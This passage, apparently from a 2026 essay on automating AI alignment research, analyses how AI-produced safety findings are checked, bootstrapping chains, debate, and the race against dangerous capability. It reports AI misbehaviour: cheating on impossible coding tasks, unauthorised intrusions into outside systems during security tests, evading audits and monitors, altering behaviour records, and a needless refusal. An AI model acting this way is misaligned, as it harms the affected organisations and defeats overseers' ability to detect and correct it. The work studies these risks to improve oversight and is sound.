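Agents did less well when they had to choose the experiments from scratch. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose small experiments, predict the results and rank the proposals. Other agents then ran all 415 experiments. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new, but AI reviewers found that only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Kanke found no evidence that an agent's top choice was better than the first experiment it had written down.

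A project can make up for poor ranking by running every experiment, as Kanke did, if each takes at most 45 minutes on one chip. It can't do that when experiments need a long training run on a frontier model, so poor judgement does the most harm on the alignment questions that already use the most compute.

AI models seem better at finding a general research direction than at producing a workable plan. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The models found the problems that researchers were working on but rarely the concrete approaches they took. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI systems, gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared, which is some evidence against the possibility that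 the models had seen opportunities people missed.

Other groups have tried to give conceptual work something like a score. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) builds on the observation that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument for it is important. The dataset contains 951 rated dialogues and critiques, each presented with existing arguments as context to make it easier to judge. Training models on ratings like these might improve their conceptual reasoning. But the models would be learning what human raters find persuasive, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt human judgement on these questions.

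### What compute could buy in late 2026

Given enough compute, AI agents can already search for methods that reduce a measured failure and do most of the engineering for other experiments. They can also make good experimental decisions if the problem is fixed and the feedback is quick. More compute doesn't reliably make them good at choosing what to measure, judging whether a measure still works on a stronger model, or deciding when to drop a failing approach and start again. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

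Nobody has measured how researchers' time divides between these kinds of work, but the division limits how much automation can speed up a project. If choosing questions and measures takes 30 percent of the time (an invented figure), agents that did everything else instantly would make research at most 3.3 times as fast. Africa guesses that using AI systems as sparring partners could roughly double the speed of formalisation. If that applied to the whole 30 percent, the limit would rise to 6.7 times.

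Africa concludes that funders should stop paying people to implement experiments and instead support experienced researchers who can set directions. Cotton-Barratt's argument also implies that people should write better measures now, because agents will soon be able to do a lot of work on whatever measures exist. If a project bought chips before looking for measures, its agents would work on the failures that happened to have benchmarks.

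In March, Africa expected human judgement about formalisation to remain necessary for at least 18 months, until about September 2027. He said this could change sooner with a tool that quickly turns a proposed definition into predictions that experiments can test. Such a tool would give conceptual questions some of the fast feedback that agents already use well.

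## Checking the results that AI researchers produce

Even if AI agents learn to work on many alignment questions, some of their answers will be wrong, and a project has to find out which ones before relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues give the fullest account of how this could go badly. They worry that honest agents could help produce a persuasive but wrong safety assessment. They set aside sabotage, and they also set aside the danger that nobody will find a way to align the next model, because a project that finds nothing at least knows it has failed.

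### What each model has to vouch for

In the bootstrapping plan, Agent 0 helps people assess Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2, and so on. Each estimate of the chance that the next agent is scheming has to be both low and well calibrated. If a project gives each of a hundred models a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming.

Because Agent 1 will be doing research, the people assessing it also have to estimate how well they will be able to judge that research. Even if Agent 1 were honest, the chain would break if nobody could tell its good work from its bad work, because nobody could trust the assessment of Agent 2.

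Mistakes can also accumulate. If people had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of wrongly approving the next model at each step, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten independent steps would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect the work to get harder to check along the chain, because more capable agents run more elaborate experiments and more capable models have more ways to misbehave. A project could take fewer, larger steps, but then each agent would have to help assess a model much more capable than itself.

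Early in the chain, people still make most of the difficult judgements. They choose what the agents should optimise, decide whether a result would hold outside the experiment, and put the evidence together. Later, agents invent the methods and measures and draft the safety assessments, perhaps using concepts that people find unfamiliar. People then review the agents' work much as a funding body reviews reports from its grant holders. If they miss a flaw in an agent's measure, it will affect every later study that optimises that measure.

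Two of the central jobs in alignment research are hard to supervise. One is deciding what the measurements mean. Nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model and weaker models trained to misbehave. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. The other job is combining many uncertain results into one probability.

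Tasks that look mechanical also require judgement. An agent searching for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build situations that might provoke them, how to interpret borderline transcripts and what to put in its report. A person who reads only the report does not see most of these decisions.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI research could contain more of them after the same human review. They give five reasons.

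Developers train models partly on human approval, which can make the remaining errors harder to detect. Imagine an agent that makes 20 errors in every hundred papers, of which reviewers catch 10. The developers train it on the reviewers' verdicts until it stops making the errors they catch. Ten errors remain, and the reviewers find none of them. Readers are no worse off, since 10 errors reached them before the training too, but the number of errors that reviewers catch no longer indicates how many remain. If the training instead taught the agent to make its weak steps look convincing, all 20 errors would get through.

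AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model under test. Human reviewers would hardly ever make this mistake themselves, so they may not think to look for it. Once someone notices such a mistake, it is easy to fix and add to a checklist, so this reason is less worrying than the others. But some clues may be too subtle for any reviewer to notice, since models can sometimes identify a text's author from very slight evidence.

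Agents that share weights and training data tend to share errors, so agreement between ten copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement between ten people. The volume of AI research also makes errors harder to catch, because hurried reviewers miss more and a safety assessment that cites thousands of studies can contain connections between them that nobody has noticed.

The last reason is that a method for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow, and careful review would not reveal a mistake in those arguments.

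Bowkis and colleagues support the argument with examples of current failings, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. They grant that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they forecast that this will get harder as agents take on work that is harder to verify. They do not measure how many errors survive review in either kind of research. Of their reasons, the one about training seems to me the strongest as a forecast, because it follows from how developers make models useful.

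### Why trial and error may not correct them

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show that a science can progress even when scientists judge ideas badly, because people keep building on a wrong idea until it fails. This works well in physics, where most ideas are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where testing is harder.

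In alignment, the failure that exposes an over-optimistic safety assessment may itself be the disaster.

The argument applies most strongly to models that can do irreparable damage. With weaker models, developers find out when they were wrong and can retrain the model and try again. It therefore matters a lot whether the lessons from weaker models still apply to models whose mistakes people might not survive. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they do, partly because current misaligned models often reveal their misalignment by stating their intentions or deceiving people clumsily.

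Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, because they can't improve reactors by letting some melt down. They rely on physics that they have tested thoroughly in safe conditions and can extend to dangerous ones. Alignment researchers have no comparably reliable theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour.

Some of the checking may still be easier than it looks. In a reply to Bowkis and colleagues, a commenter who works on verifying physical AI systems describes how engineers measure coverage. They list the situations that matter, record how many the tests have covered, and keep searching for situations missing from the list. This replaces part of one large judgement with many small checks. The commenter accepts that this method doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, or how to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

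### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the persona selection model, according to which a language model acts out a character its training brought out. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before any studies, the next agent is as likely to be scheming as to be safe. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9, and a scheming model passes with probability 0.3. If the studies are independent, each pass cuts the odds of scheming to a third of what they were:

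odds of scheming after n passes = (0.3 ÷ 0.9)^n = (1/3)^n

After ten passes, the odds are 1 to 59,049, which leaves a probability of about 0.002 percent.

Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that if it is false, a scheming model passes as often as a safe one. In a hundred such projects, 50 models are safe and 50 are scheming. The studies would catch nearly all of the 40 scheming models for which the assumption holds. The other 10 pass as often as the 50 safe ones, so among the models that pass everything, 10 in 60 are scheming, or about 17 percent. The formula becomes

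odds of scheming after n passes = 0.8 × (1/3)^n + 0.2

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |

With the shared assumption, the first three studies account for nearly all of the reduction in the probability. The next seven lower it by two percentage points, and a thousand more would lower it by almost nothing. A project that used its chips to run more studies of the same kind would get a longer safety assessment but almost the same risk.

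Different evidence helps much more. One further pass in a study that doesn't depend on the assumption would lower the probability from 17 to about 6 percent. If five of the ten studies rested on one assumption and five on another, each with its own 20 percent chance of being false, the probability after ten passes would be about 4 percent. Testing the assumption directly could help as much. If a test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20 to 5 percent, the probability after the ten original passes would be about 5 percent.

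In practice, people don't know the 20 percent, and often don't know what the shared assumption is. Another commenter on the paper compares this with the models banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts estimated how often borrowers would default together using data from years when house prices only rose. Each model looked sound by the standards of the time, and many failed together when prices fell. More careful arithmetic on the same data would probably not have helped, because the data contained no fall in prices.

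Comparing papers two at a time can miss connections among them. Suppose you toss two coins and record each result, along with whether they matched. Any two of these three records are independent, but together they determine the third. Studies can depend on one another in the same way. The connections can also change suddenly if the next agent has a new ability that undermines an assumption many older studies made.

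Bowkis and colleagues consider reducing the amount of evidence people have to read. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies, then testing whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new studies properly. But if the original conclusions all rested on a false assumption, new studies that allowed perfect predictions would preserve the error.

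A reply to the paper predicts that people will discount AI results rather than believe too many of them. Knowing that some of the research is bad but not which parts, they might give millions of AI papers only as much weight as thousands of human ones. The main harm would be lost productivity. Careful readers seem likely to react this way, which would greatly reduce what a project gets for its compute.

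However, discounting doesn't protect a project if people apply it to one study at a time. Suppose readers treat each pass as multiplying the odds of safety by 1.5 instead of 3. Ten passes still bring the probability of scheming down to 1.7 percent, a tenth of the 17 percent that remains because of the shared assumption. The discount has to apply to the whole body of work, and its size depends on how the studies are connected. One commenter has been building an interface that displays each study's assumptions and datasets, so people can see when three results depend on the same data, but hasn't yet found a version good enough for daily use.

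### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can check AI research, because reading it is only one way to do so. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study string theory, or can look at who wrote the book and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation, and most real judgements mix them. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

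Researchers reading one another's papers can usually assume that a colleague was trying to find the truth, so they look for honest mistakes. They have less reason to assume this of an AI researcher, so their confidence in a result has to depend more on the work itself. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so there is no agreed standard for an AI researcher to meet.

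Carlsmith narrows the task by asking only for research as good as that of the best human experts. He compares three kinds of work by how people can check the results. In the first, they need only check whether a number went up. In the second, ordinary science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they have a good record of answering, thanks to experiments and mathematics. In the third, conceptual work such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think and argue, and often still disagree. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in the third group because physicists could test its predictions.

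Much alignment research is ordinary science by this standard, with some advantages over other fields. Researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, and their experiments run at the speed of computers. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can check this kind of work by AIs about as well as they check biology or physics.

He also thinks people can probably build a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher without major conceptual advances that no experiment could test. A project could then use AI systems to run a huge number of experiments on evaluation itself, and use what it learned to check conceptual research. But he accepts that even the safety assessment for that first AI researcher is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at this. The disagreement is about whether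 people are good enough at it to assess one early model, before the research has improved their methods.

### Trusting what a model learned on easier tasks

If people can't grade a task, they can train a model on related tasks they can grade and hope the skill carries over. Carlsmith describes a way to gather evidence on whether it will. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that a model trained on the easier levels will do well on level 3. The weak-to-strong experiments test a similar kind of generalization.

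Bowkis and colleagues point out that the last step remains a guess because nobody can grade level 3. They imagine training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model may get very good at predicting something other than honesty. People would need either a theory that predicts how skills carry over or a better way to grade the hard task, which is what they lacked in the first place.

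Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors and now chief scientist of a new alignment organisation called Resolution, distrusts this method more than most people at the AI companies do. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described Sparrow, a Google DeepMind project that trained a model to answer factual questions without saying racist things. After the team taught the model to write poetry, it still answered questions politely, but it would write extremely racist poems.

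The interviewer suggested that more capable models would not make such a crude mistake. Irving replied that a recent Claude model had refused a routine question about his rental contract, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack. That is weak evidence, since a separate safety filter may have caused the refusal. His better argument is that all the evidence so far comes from models that are below human level in many ways. At some point, a chain of agents has to move from work that people can check to work that they can't. Good results on the work people can check are some evidence about the work they can't, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

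### Debate and decomposition

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that an honest debater has the advantage, because it can point to the flaw in a false argument, and the judge then needs to understand only that step. Decomposition splits a difficult question into smaller ones whose answers people can check, then combines those answers.

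Experiments with human debaters revealed a problem with debate that researchers have not solved. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. When a debater found a way to win dishonestly, she changed the rules and ran the debates again. She eventually found a flaw she couldn't fix. A false argument could be so complicated that neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the judge had no reason to agree.

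If an argument has a hundred steps that each look 99 percent certain, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the conclusion is probably unsupported. But a judge who checks any one step will probably find it sound, and an honest debater who can't locate the bad step can only guess. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving describes it as a limit on any method of this kind, because the AI systems can be better at defending a false claim than at finding its flaw.

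Experiments with current models can't show how serious the problem is. According to Irving, debates between these models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, while people can argue productively for hours. Debates between much stronger systems might go better or fail in different ways.

Decomposing the question of whether a model is safe leaves some smaller questions that need expert judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true in alignment.

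The answers also have to be recombined. This is simple in a deductive argument, because the conclusion is true if every step is. But a safety assessment consists of probabilities, and multiplying them as if they were independent can give a result that is wrong by a factor of thousands, as the ten studies show. Bowkis and colleagues know of no oversight method that handles this satisfactorily.

Researchers can at least test these methods on problems with known answers. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory unaided, would then try to reach the same results with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, and also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to find them.

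A project could scale up these experiments with compute. Success would show that a method helps non-experts judge as well as experts, but it would be weaker evidence that the method could help experts judge work beyond their own level. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained crowd workers could evaluate new string theory, however finely the task was divided, and experts facing superhuman research might be in the same position.

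Resolution, the organisation that Irving and others founded in 2026, is trying to add mathematical theory as a second check. Its researchers want AI agents to alternate between proofs and experiments, so that a false idea has to get past both. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 percent of an agent's ideas are right, and that experiments pass 90 percent of right ideas and 30 percent of wrong ones. A quarter of the ideas that pass would be right. If proofs filtered the ideas equally well and their errors were independent of the experiments' errors, half of the ideas that passed both would be right.

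The proofs would be about simplified models of training, so they couldn't guarantee anything about a real system. A proof and an experiment could also still share a mistaken assumption. Resolution also plans to have models from one company check work by models from another. This should remove some shared errors, though models from different companies are still trained on much of the same text. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems is scheming.

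### When the researcher is not honest

All these methods get weaker if the AI researcher is trying to mislead people. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's code, where a review that reliably catches accidental bugs may miss ones the employee has deliberately hidden. Scientific review has rarely had to withstand sustained sabotage, so its track record offers little reassurance. Evidence about how a model generalises also becomes unreliable, since a deceptive model could behave well only on the tasks that people can grade. It could also withhold good research, which reviewers can't detect by checking the work it submits.

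In the bootstrapping plan, everything Agent 0 contributes therefore depends on the assumption that it is honest, much as the ten studies depend on their shared assumption. Suppose that people put a 5 percent chance on Agent 0 scheming, that Agent 0 does all ten studies of Agent 1, and that a scheming Agent 0 would let a scheming Agent 1 pass as easily as a safe one. Ten passes would then leave about a 5 percent chance that Agent 1 is scheming, instead of 0.002 percent. More research by Agent 0 would not reduce that figure, but better evidence about Agent 0 would, as would studies that people could verify for themselves.

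Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with the risk that AI researchers will scheme. First, the early ones may not scheme. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that that year's models were scheming, and he expected the first capable AI researchers to resemble them if they arrived soon. Second, if AI researchers did scheme by default, people might be able to detect or prevent it. Failing that, people could use possibly scheming systems only for work they can check very thoroughly, mainly experiments and mathematics. He calls this last option scary and would accept it only temporarily, to produce enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

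So the plan depends on how well people can assess a model like Agent 0 today. Some of the best evidence comes from an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems in four incidents. All four happened during cybersecurity tests by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

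Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added such tests but expects other gaps to remain. It calls reliably detecting every failure before deployment an unsolved problem.

The first investigation also reached the wrong explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After examining the records more thoroughly, its researchers concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue the task and had been reckless about possible harm. The researchers now think they should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs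 based on its own account of them. An automated monitor would probably have missed the most serious incident because it would have accepted the model's stated reasoning.

People also misjudged evidence they had before release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. One had practised on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for stopping. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the version without the practice because employees found it easier to work with. The company now believes dropping the practice tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned.

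None of this shows that the models were scheming. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight. METR is investigating independently. But the audits missed a failure that the models did not try to hide, so a clean result from them would be weak evidence about a model that was trying to hide one.

The episode is also some evidence against the bleakest view of trial and error, because Anthropic learned more about what had gone wrong, added new tests and improved its monitoring. In a simulation of the worst incident, newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5, although nobody knows how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. But the correction was slow. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after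 an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. By then the company had trained several newer models, any of which could have been the next agent in a chain.

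## Whether automated alignment research comes before dangerous capability

Even well-checked findings can come too late, as Anthropic's did with the January incident. Alignment findings have to be available before somebody builds a system that could cause a catastrophe or escape human control.

### The timing condition

The research arrives in time if

A + W ≤ D + P

A is the date when AI systems become useful for alignment research, and W is the time their work then takes. D is the date when developers would otherwise reach dangerous capability, and P is any delay to D that someone can arrange.

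Take an imaginary project for which AI researchers become useful in month 6 and dangerous capability would arrive in month 24. Its experiments would take 24 months on the chips it has given to alignment, but more chips would let it divide them among more agents. The rest of the work takes 12 months however many chips there are, because some ideas have to wait for others and because people have to review the results and agree on a safety assessment. If this part begins when the experiments end, a project with n times the chips finishes in month

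6 + 24/n + 12

The project finishes in month 42 with its original chips, 18 months late, but quadrupling the chips lets it finish in month 24, just in time.

But the agents can do capability research too. Suppose they double its speed from month 6 onward. The 18 months between useful researchers and dangerous capability then become nine, and dangerous capability arrives in month 15. No number of chips would let the project finish in time, because it would last until month 18 even if its experiments were instant.

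| Chips for alignment | Work finishes | Dangerous capability in month 24 | Dangerous capability in month 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | Month 42 | 18 months late | 27 months late |
| 2 times | Month 30 | 6 months late | 15 months late |
| 4 times | Month 24 | On time | 9 months late |
| 24 times | Month 19 | 5 months to spare | 4 months late |

Compute directly shortens only one part of W. Extra chips might also make A earlier, because the project could use them to train better AI researchers, but those researchers would make D earlier too. P depends mostly on decisions and agreements, such as those a joint project might make.

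People can start some of the other 12 months of work early. If they did four months of it before month 6, for example by building tests and settling what a safety assessment must contain, a project with 24 times the chips would finish in month 15, exactly on time in the harder case. For simplicity, the example puts the two parts end to end. In practice they would overlap, and fast AI researchers would speed up some of the serial work.

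### Why dangerous capability could come first

The skills that let an AI system run alignment experiments also let it run capability experiments. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that forecasts of automated AI research usually divide the job into software engineering (writing the code and running the experiments) and research taste. Alignment experiments need both. So automated researchers are unlikely to become useful for alignment much before they start to speed up capability research, and the company that owns them chooses which work they do.

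Capability research also gets quicker feedback than research on alignment questions that have no agreed score. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment for this kind of reason, that capability gains will feed on themselves, and that oversight will break down as the number of agents grows. Faster capability research produces better capability researchers, and alignment research doesn't obviously improve its own researchers in the same way.

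Alignment research can bring dangerous capability closer. Kim, in *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the answers that people prefer. Researchers proposed it in 2017 as alignment work, and about five years later it was crucial to making language models useful. Kim expects the same to happen with automated researchers. A company can't get much from an AI researcher that games every evaluation of its work, so solving that alignment problem also makes the researcher worth using on capabilities. If a new way of checking AI research shortened the imaginary project by four months but also brought dangerous capability four months closer, the project would gain nothing.

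### Why useful alignment work could come first

AI systems have already done useful alignment research on scored tasks, when outside reviewers thought the systems posed little danger. Anthropic published its first study of agents on a scored alignment task in April 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. It is still unclear whether useful automated conceptual research will also come before dangerous capability, because the agents that failed at open-ended questions may need to become much more capable first, and nobody knows whether they would remain manageable.

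Kim thinks the first automated researchers probably won't be capable enough to be very dangerous if they are misaligned. They might try to deceive their evaluators, but people would catch them fairly easily and stop using them. If aligning them turned out to be hard, companies would have no useful automated researchers for a while, which would give everyone more time.

That depends on people noticing when models misbehave. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives three reasons to expect people to get worse at this. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to alter the records of their own behaviour. He adds that the agents in the summer's worst incident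 had reasonable scores on alignment tests. OpenAI was evaluating those agents on cybersecurity tasks when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An early automated researcher that schemed badly would alert people to the problem, but they could mistake a more skilled schemer for a good researcher.

The other hope is that developers hold capability at the level where AI researchers are useful but manageable. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two ways to respond safely when AI labour is driving capability research very fast. Either safety work grows fast enough to keep up, which slow human researchers probably can't manage alone, or developers hold back frontier capabilities until it is safe to continue. The two work well together, since a company that stops training more capable models can keep running its existing ones on alignment research.

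Restraint could also free a lot of compute. Kokotajlo cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their compute for AI research and development, and suggests cutting this to, say, 10 percent. Safety gets 6 percent of research compute at Anthropic, which would be roughly 3 percent of the company's total compute if research takes half. If Anthropic gave safety a quarter of the freed compute, that share would rise from 3 to 13 percent. This is more than a fourfold increase, and four times the chips was enough for the imaginary project to succeed in the easier case.

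Kim worries that finding a method that reliably aligns systems at one level of capability may take a researcher at the next level. If so, a project that held capability constant would never find the method, and would have to go ahead with researchers it had not yet learned to align. The August experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved a slightly more capable model is some evidence against Kim's concern, though it covered only ten measured failures.

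### The critical period

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. In the timing condition, this period runs from A to D + P. It is short because the automated researchers also speed up capability work.

The idea is attractive because AI could do an enormous amount of research in a short period. Kim describes a version in which AI researchers achieve in one day what the field now achieves in a year. Six months at that speed would equal about 180 years of today's research, and almost nothing people did beforehand would matter. At twice today's speed, six months would equal one year, and preparation would matter a great deal. Anyone who plans to leave the work until the critical period is therefore relying on a very large speedup in alignment research specifically.

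Plans for automated alignment rely on this bet to different degrees. Under OpenAI's Superalignment plan, most of the research would have come near the end of the team's four years. Finnveden's coalition would do all its work during the months it was ahead. Neither plan rules out earlier work by people.

Critics mostly doubt that the necessary work can go that fast. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* blames slow institutions, and Soares blames work that must be done in sequence. Kim accepts that future automated researchers may make far more progress on training methods than we see today, but thinks good alignment benchmarks need a depth of understanding that may be hard to automate. That is a reason to build the benchmarks now, so that they are ready when automated researchers arrive. Irving's concern is different. According to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026, he thinks the companies'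 alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working beyond human-level systems, when the critical period would matter most.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

The newest evidence suggests that the gap between useful AI researchers and dangerous capability may already be shrinking. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reviewed its internal data. The blogger Zvi quotes their conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,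 which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. AI still helps mostly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions and notes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

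Progress that is twice as fast implies a much larger gain in labour, for the reasons the production formula gave. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, goes through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Capability grows through bigger training runs and through better algorithms. If the runs grow at the old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
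2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays on its old path, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A pace 2 to 3 times as fast then needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra puts the figure today at very roughly 10 times.

Anthropic's staff give a similar number. Those with the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence. They also fit a little poorly with Anthropic's estimate in the spring that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was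 then seeing. Redwood Research was sceptical of that estimate at the time, and notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, doubling progress takes about eight times the labour. If the uplift has since about tripled and progress has doubled, the spring estimate was too reassuring.

Several findings count against a recent speedup. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. IFP reports that Epoch AI's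 benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Zvi responds that the acceleration shows up only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did so to avoid helping rivals go faster. METR had the access to judge and took no payment from Anthropic, so its conclusion deserves a good deal of weight, but readers still have to take it on trust.

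A project that plans to stop at a safe level also has to know when it has reached that level, and Anthropic's own reporting lagged behind its progress. Its public risk report in August described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was worded less confidently, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used its figures to calculate an implied speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, and that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best earlier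 pace. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone, a system that does well-defined tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people set the priorities. It next aims to build an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August, and Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which it leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolating a six-month rise by another year is risky, especially when the remaining work is the hardest to hand over.

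Nobody appears to have published a comparable speedup estimate for alignment research. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, which alignment has fewer of. If capability research is now twice as fast and unscored alignment work is only slightly faster, the imaginary project is already in the last column of the table.

In a more hopeful scenario from IFP, full automation only keeps capability growing at its present rate. This could happen if progress on checkable problems such as mathematics doesn't carry over to messy real-world tasks, or if data runs short. Dangerous capability would then come later, and the critical period would last longer than 6 to 12 months. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident.

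### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan for alignment. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself.

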